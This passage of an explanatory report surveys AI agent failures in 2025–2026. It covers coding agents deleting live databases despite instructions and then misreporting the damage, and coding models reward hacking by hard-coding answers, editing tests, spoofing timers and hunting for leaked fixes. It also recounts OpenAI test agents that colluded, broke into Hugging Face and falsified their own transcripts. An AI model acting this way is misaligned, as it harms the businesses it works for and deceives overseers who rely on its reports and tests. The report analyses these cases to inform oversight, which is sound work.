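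Most products also rely on training and filters, which have improved. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that in its own tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. Such figures depend on how hard the attackers try, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found. In December OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Limits on what an assistant can do are more dependable, because they still work after a filter has missed an attack.

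### A database deleted during a freeze

Coding agents deleted two companies' live data without any attacker being involved. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to stop making changes without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

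The agent's messages after the deletion were also unreliable. It said the deletion could not be undone, but Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's ordinary rollback feature. In Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), he said he should have challenged the agent's account and would have found it was wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" (eWeek, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, 2026).

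Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze only in conversation, so it could still delete data. The agent failed to follow the instruction, and data was lost because no safeguard blocked the deletion. Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if the agent ignores instructions.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar deletion did more damage on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud company, and used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a long account the day after the deletion, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026).

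The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it encountered a login credential that did not match. It then found an access token for Railway in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web addresses, but it could also be used to delete stored data. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds and a single command.

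Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. According to the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly to Railway's servers deleted the volume immediately. The deletion also hid the volume's backups.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he believed the newer data might be gone for good.

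Railway kept separate backups at another location in case of disasters, and on Sunday Crane announced that the company had recovered the data. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that this took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. The harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and repair work, much less than Crane's original post suggests.

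### The argument over who was to blame

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that had not worked, and blamed Railway even more. He argued that Railway's tokens gave unlimited power, and that the company deleted data without confirmation and stored backups in the same volume as the data. Some readers replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age.

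Cooper emphasised the customer's role, describing a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Abdelwahab disputed that all tokens were unlimited, since customers could create one for a single project, but conceded that Railway's setup process made it easy to create one that was too powerful. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct commands and to the deletion of backups.

A project token might have helped less than this suggests. Railway's project tokens limited where the holder could act, but Abdelwahab did not describe any limit on which actions they allowed. PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses, presumably including those of its live service. If so, a token for the live project alone would still have reached the live database. Preventing the deletion would have required a token limited to managing web addresses, so Crane was right to ask for limits by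 type of operation.

Executives at security companies, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* (2026), also saw the deletion as a failure of access control. Their companies sell access-control products, so they have an interest in this diagnosis, but the facts support it. The AI Incident Database automatically classifies the case under "lack of capability or robustness", which fits the agent's apparent mistake about what it was deleting. However, the mistake would have done almost no harm if the deletion had been delayed by 48 hours, so the case belongs mainly under missing safeguards.

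An ordinary script with a faulty credential would have stopped, but this agent looked for another way to continue and came across a powerful token. It did not need to break into anything, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face three months later. People who leave tokens in files usually assume that nobody will use them for an unrelated job, which is no longer a safe assumption.

Crane asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. A delay is probably better protection, because people also approve things by mistake, and it gives them time to notice. A 48-hour delay works only if someone is likely to notice the problem in that time, as PocketOS's customers would have.

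### Why the "confession" proves little

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presented the reply as the agent "on the record", and many headlines called it a confession.

When a language model explains an earlier action, it writes new text based on the conversation so far, whereas a person who confesses may remember what they were thinking. In this case, the conversation already included the instructions, the deletion and a question from an upset user, so an apology that matched the model's actions to the rules it had broken was a likely continuation whatever caused the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026) makes the related point that such systems can produce apologetic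 language to satisfy the user without understanding the consequences of what they did.

Experiments confirm that models can wrongly explain how they reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

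Some of the confession is easy to check. For example, a log of the agent's actions would show whether it read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume. The rule that the agent quoted was about *git* commands, which manage versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. So although Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the agent had disregarded a key safeguard against destructive commands, the agent had not plainly broken the wording of that rule. A careful developer would still apply the same caution to deleting a volume.

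The claim about guessing is harder to test because it concerns the cause. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* (2026) warned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. His post reproduces the command and the confession but no log of the steps between them. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, since the outcome and Crane's question could not have influenced it. The best test would be to repeat the task many times in a harmless copy of the system, changing one thing at a time. If the agent rarely deleted a volume clearly labelled as live but often deleted one without a label, that would support the explanation that it mistook the live volume for a staging one.

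## 2025–2026: coding models that pass the test without doing the task

Coding models also fail in ways that earn them a high score in training and on benchmarks, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's database gained nothing by it. They can earn that score because a program can pass its tests without doing the task.

Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks from real software projects. The model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature, changes the code and submits the result. A scorer then runs a set of tests. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), a submission that passes every test counts as solving the task and earns the reward.

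Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number, and the scorer tries it on 15, 28 and 97. This program passes all three tests:

```
def largest_prime_factor(n):
    answers = {15: 5, 28: 7, 97: 97}
    return answers[n]
```

A program that hard-codes the test answers does no arithmetic and crashes on any number not in the tests, but it earns the same reward as a correct program. Hiding the tests prevents this trick, but it doesn't stop a model from searching the computer for them or changing the program that runs them.

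Training on hard tasks is especially likely to reinforce cheating. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and 9 of those succeed. If 80 per cent of the honest attempts succeed, training rewards 792 of them, and the cheats make up about 1 per cent of all rewarded attempts. If only 2 per cent of the honest attempts succeed, training rewards about 20 of them, and the same 9 cheats make up almost a third of the total.

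### METR's study of June 2025

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. The clearest results were for o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. METR had tested o3 on RE-Bench, a small set of open-ended research problems such as making a program run as fast as possible, and on HCAST, a much broader collection of software tasks.

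Some of the cheats were elaborate. On tasks scored by speed, o3 replaced the clock function the scorer relied on, so that a slow program appeared fast. In another run, it searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it.

METR found reward hacking in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on RE-Bench but in less than 1 per cent on HCAST. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward-hacked in every run. METR thought the difference was probably because the RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring program. Such a large difference between benchmarks is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how often a model cheats.

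METR also tried telling the model not to cheat, and Rogero reprints the results. The model reward hacked in 80 per cent of runs under the original instructions. The rate was still 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat", 70 per cent with "Please do not reward hack", and 95 per cent when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Telling the model that its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease gave a rate of 70 per cent. If METR ran each version about 20 times, as the round percentages suggest, chance could easily account for differences of this size. The results therefore show that asking the model not to cheat didn't reliably stop it, but not that asking made the cheating worse.

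### Tests that contradict the instructions

Researchers often have to read a model's code to find out whether it cheated, because a real solution and a trick both pass the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took programming puzzles and real bugs from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified respectively, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one puzzle, the right answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. They told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so it could pass only by breaking the instructions.

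With one altered answer per task, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks based on real bugs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70 per cent, and the newer Claude models Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed 54 and 48 per cent. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the puzzles.

The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models used more varied tricks. One test required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created a type of object that counts as equal to any text. When a test required two different answers to the same question, Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a function that counted its calls and gave a different answer the second time.

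The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated on the puzzles. When the instructions asked for a function that matched the description and said not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. With the strictest wording, which told them to stop if a test was flawed, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time and o3 33 per cent. On a version of the real bugs with two contradictory tests, the stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

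A pass under the looser wording is arguably not cheating. Programmers often treat tests as the more exact statement of what a client wants, so a model that follows the tests may have resolved a contradiction in the usual way. This argument has some force for the rates above 85 per cent, but it doesn't excuse the 76 per cent, because those models had instructions to stop.

Letting the models end the task with a short message asking for human help reduced cheating more than a prohibition did. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Without the option, a model that had found the flaw still received a report of failed tests after each submission and could stop the failures only by cheating.

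Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests, which cut cheating almost to zero but made the models worse at the original tasks. A second model used to detect cheating caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases on the puzzles, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the real bugs. In one case, Opus 4.1 made a program prefer an outdated setting that the task was supposed to phase out, and the monitoring model accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility".

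### Looking up the published fix

Ordinary benchmarks are easier to cheat on because their tasks usually come from bugs that people have already fixed, and the fix may still be somewhere on the computer. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes the training of a new agent model, reports that the model used a Git command to display the published fix for a bug in Django, a popular web framework, and then made the same change. On other tasks it copied finished code from leftover build files or from a second folder. The developers deleted the leftovers and the Git history that revealed the fixes, and began restoring the test files before each scoring run.

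Such copying can account for much of a benchmark score. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, which makes the coding tool used at PocketOS. Cursor reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark and judged that 63 per cent of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution. The figure is approximate because an AI model made these judgements.

Gui tested whether models would look for leaked answers in an environment that had none. Nearly every leading model did so on some problems. They searched the project's history, then Git's internal files, and finally the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, and doesn't see it as a sign of intelligence.

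This explanation is plausible, but Gui compared finished models, and companies keep the details of their training private. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the leaks and one without, and compare how often they searched. Closing leaks during training is also difficult. According to Rogero, when the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba blocked some ways of reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried others.

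Gui found that attempts to recover the answer were concentrated on the hardest problems, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were easy in their original form. Both findings can be true, because Gui counted attempts and Zhong and colleagues counted successes. A model must understand a large project before it can make a contradictory test pass there, so it can fail at cheating as well as at the task.

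### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an experiment on whether a model that learns to cheat in training also starts to misbehave in other ways. The researchers took a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and trained it on more text, including documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. One trick was to make the program quit early with the code that normally signals success, so that the tests never ran. The researchers then trained the model on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its Claude models, choosing ones they knew to be vulnerable to cheating.

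The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its results worsened on a range of other tests, though nobody had trained it to misbehave on them. In one test, it had to help with a safety research project that included a program for detecting reward hacking. In 12 per cent of runs it tried to sabotage the work, for instance by writing a detector that would perform badly.

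Anthropic then applied the usual training on human preferences. Afterwards, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in more complex tasks, so testing only conversations would not have revealed the remaining problem.

The remedy that attracted the most attention was *inoculation prompting*, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

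*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives the wording of five training conditions. The most permissive reads, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", with the explanation that this will help the developers find weak points. A milder one states only that the goal is to make the grading script pass. The third is neutral, the fourth forbids reward hacks, and the last adds that "only dangerously misaligned AIs" would use them.

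The usual explanation is that the model has learned from human writing, in which people who cheat when they have been told not to also tend to lie and betray trust. Training that rewards forbidden cheating may therefore strengthen this whole pattern. If the instructions permit the trick, using it is obedience and has no such associations. By this reasoning, a stern prohibition could backfire if the model learns that breaking it earns reward. Rogero says that the reasons inoculation works are still poorly understood, and that later research has found gaps in it. The Anthropic researchers recommended it as one defence among several.

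The experiment shows that the spread can happen with realistic tasks, but not how often it happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks. It also leaves the cheating itself in place. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether good character could prevent that. Its researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow written rules or values, then rewarded it on coding tasks where it could cheat. The character training did not prevent reward hacking, as measured on ImpossibleBench.

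### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) ran into a practical consequence of cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June. METR summarises what a model can do as a *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the two are equally likely.

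GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted such runs:

| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
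| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

How METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon. For example, a model might make ten runs on tasks that take a person 16 hours, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. If the cheats count as failures, its success rate is 30 per cent and its horizon is below 16 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above 16 hours. If METR leaves them out, the model solved three of six, which puts the horizon at 16 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, so a handful of disputed runs can move the whole curve.

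None of the three rules is neutral. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Of the three estimates, 11.3 hours best measures the work the model actually did, but it may well understate what the model could do.

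METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the general trend in AI. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the report. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tests that reject correct programs

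Scorers also make the opposite mistake and fail programs that work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that the company had selected in 2024 to exclude faulty ones. The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

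Most often, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task asked for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer had chosen, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In other cases, the tests covered more than the description did. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.

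The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to be faulty. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 per cent.

Faulty tests also favour models that already know the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from Django's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the published fixes or task descriptions from memory. Remembering a fix isn't cheating the way editing a test is, since the model may not know another way to write the code. But a test that accepts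 only the original programmer's choices favours a model that remembers or copies the fix over one that solves the problem, and using such a test in training rewards models for looking for leaked answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. Its AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers identified 249. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests that were too weak. The human reviewers thought that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was that an incomplete solution could pass.

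The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks and failed about 144. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or the copying that Cursor found may explain others.

### Whether the models know that they are cheating

Unlike the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object, language models have been trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and cheating. The useful question is whether their behaviour depends on the difference between what the scorer rewards and what people want.

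Their written reasoning sometimes mentions this difference. Rogero reproduces notes that OpenAI models wrote during training, including one that proposes to "fudge by making analyze worthless and always verifying as true". Programmers call any quick fix a "hack", so that word alone proves little, but this note plainly describes defeating a check. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

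METR reported in 2025 that models disavowed cheating when asked about it and could tell that users did not want it. Answers given after the event are weak evidence of what caused it, as with the PocketOS "confession", but these answers do show that the models had not simply misunderstood the task.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are more convincing. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained o3 further to hold particular beliefs about what its users wanted and what its grader would reward. According to Rogero, o3 favoured the grader when the two conflicted, increasingly so as its reinforcement learning progressed.

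A smaller test suggests that a newer model distinguishes between kinds of test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, cheated in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34 per cent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work "very tentative", since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. The line may instead have acted as a hint to behave well. Either way, Fable 5.2 could avoid cheating and usually did when it had a reason to.

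The same underlying model also showed awareness of tests in Anthropic's safety audits. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that in 43 per cent of transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company doesn't say in which direction or by how much the choices changed. Anthropic accepts that such awareness makes behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

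OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

All this makes the low cheating rates that some models achieved in late 2026 harder to interpret. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11 per cent, and Grok most, at 78 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that a tracker from the security company Gray Swan put Opus 5.5 at 4.1 per cent, GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8.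 On a benchmark that peralice's group is still developing, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time. The large gaps between models probably reflect differences in training, but one model's rate can vary sevenfold with the choice of tasks.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open cheating partly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch bad behaviour and that the company would report it. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The concern had some basis, because OpenAI had told METR of cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Training against a monitor can teach models to avoid detection. Rogero cites an OpenAI study in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

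Records of ordinary work are a useful check because a model is less likely to treat that work as a test. The research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of people using coding agents, looking for false claims of success and attempts to weaken review. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both and rated nearly 2 per cent as severe.

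## 2026: agents under test that broke into real systems

When coding models cheat, they usually only spoil a score. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test broke into the working systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the case and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A separate account published the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), described what the agents did and wrote. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

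### A test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The model proves that it got in by retrieving a *flag*, an arbitrary piece of data that the software protects. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the most its models could do.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. About 95 per cent of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

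A flaw in a program doesn't always give an attacker a way in, and it can be hard to tell whether it does. As a result, ExploitGym's developers accidentally included many impossible tasks. They estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been answered correctly by any of its models.

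Thirty to forty per cent of 898 is about 270 to 360 tasks, which is 70 to 160 more than the models had failed to answer. Either the developers' estimate is too high, or models had found some flags in a way the test was not meant to allow.

Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

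### A check that did not exist

The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other approaches anyway. Within hours of making contact, they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the software.

OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags. The ExploitGym paper describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw, but OpenAI had not built that check into its version of the test. Some agents had got onto the internet and read the paper, and they wrongly concluded that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI said the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

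Wijk and colleagues often write that agents "believed" or "wanted" something, judging by the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. That reasoning suggests that the imaginary check influenced most of what the agents did next. They tried to make it look as if they had properly solved an impossible task. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to notice, and many looked for ways to remove the evidence.

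If the agents had known how the scorer worked, they could have submitted their flags and finished. Hugging Face might then have escaped the break-in, but OpenAI would have received false results and might have concluded that its models were better at hacking than they were. Adding the missing check would not have solved the problem either, because the agents already believed they had to defeat it.

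### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The agents made contact through an internal service they all used to install software. One of them left a request for help there on the evening of 8 July, and others found it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this improvised message board and sent over a thousand messages.

Running so many agents at once made this much more likely. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaving a note for the others, the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent. The other agents then only have to come across the note.

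By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. A recruiter told one agent that it had nothing to lose because it was already poisoned.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents used them to get into the company's systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help, and about 700 eventually took part. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. Stealing answers was a weaker motive, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no answer.

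This corrects the usual short version, in which an AI stole the answer key to a test. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents looking for solutions online, which is how some of the activity began. But according to OpenAI's summary, many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, which partly supports the investigators' view.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. Modal said its own platform was not compromised, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second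 account during model testing* (2026).

Many agents wrote that the attack was wrong or outside their task, but joined in anyway. One stopped because it judged that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop private data from being moved. The model's training had therefore given it some sense of what was off limits, but in most agents a message from another agent was enough to override that sense.

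### False entries in the record

The agents also found ways to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined. All the cases they saw were small, easily spotted tests of the method. They could not rule out more careful falsification, which would be harder to detect.

OpenAI's account in its technical report is more reassuring. The company acknowledges attempts to alter records but says none of those it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are consistent only if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received. False entries in the transcripts still matter, because people also use transcripts to investigate incidents.

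Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI both concluded that the agents were trying to mislead the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent's reasoning about altering its transcript mentioned deceiving people, and OpenAI found little evidence of such reasoning. That makes the behaviour less sinister than a cover-up, though a method that fools a scorer may also fool a person who reads the transcript.

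### What three investigators could check in six days

OpenAI invited the investigators for two days, then twice more, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They looked for the agent that wrote each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and from this estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The figures for agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable.

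Their account of what the agents were thinking is less certain. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise them. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no instance of it misleading them, but could not rule out that it had. They had no access to the research model that carried out most of the attack.

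Still, the agents wrote this reasoning before and during the attack, so it is better evidence of motive than the PocketOS agent's "confession".

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. They also did not cover the following week, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

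OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used, and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

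### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report covers a longer period, and shows that the company had several chances to prevent the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test could continue |
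| 4–5 July | An outage caused by heavy agent activity, then signs that agents had administrator access | Engineers closed the known routes and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The entry for 27 June is the most damaging. Some responders had found the message board and linked it to the same test two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI says the board was not apparent to the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later and were deciding whether to resume testing.

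In a later review, OpenAI found that agents in a separate training run had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May, before the July attack. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the first break-in. The attack had died down well before then. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity to many agents' runs ending on 12 July and to the lack of useful clues about the scorer.

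OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the system with the benefit of hindsight, so this is not a fair test of how the system would handle a new kind of incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

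### Other tests that reached real systems

The July attack led other organisations to check their own tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 4 August, OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) described two more cases, one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and one at Irregular, a company that tests them for security risks. In September, outside researchers described another case, involving a German programming website that anyone could edit.

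| Case | Agents' objective | Harm | Found or reported by | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Pass ExploitGym | Stolen credentials, code and some private data | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role |
| UK AI Security Institute | Retrieve a flag from simulated networks | Unauthorised use of outside accounts and services | The institute's own monitoring | 7 to 10 days |
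| Irregular, with an OpenAI model | Find hidden information in a simulated network | Break-in at one real website | Irregular | 6 days after Irregular told OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | Three organisations breached, and malicious software run on 15 systems | Anthropic | Up to 4 months |
| German wiki | Find information online against the clock | Unwanted pages that the administrator had to delete | Outside researchers | 3 to 4 months |

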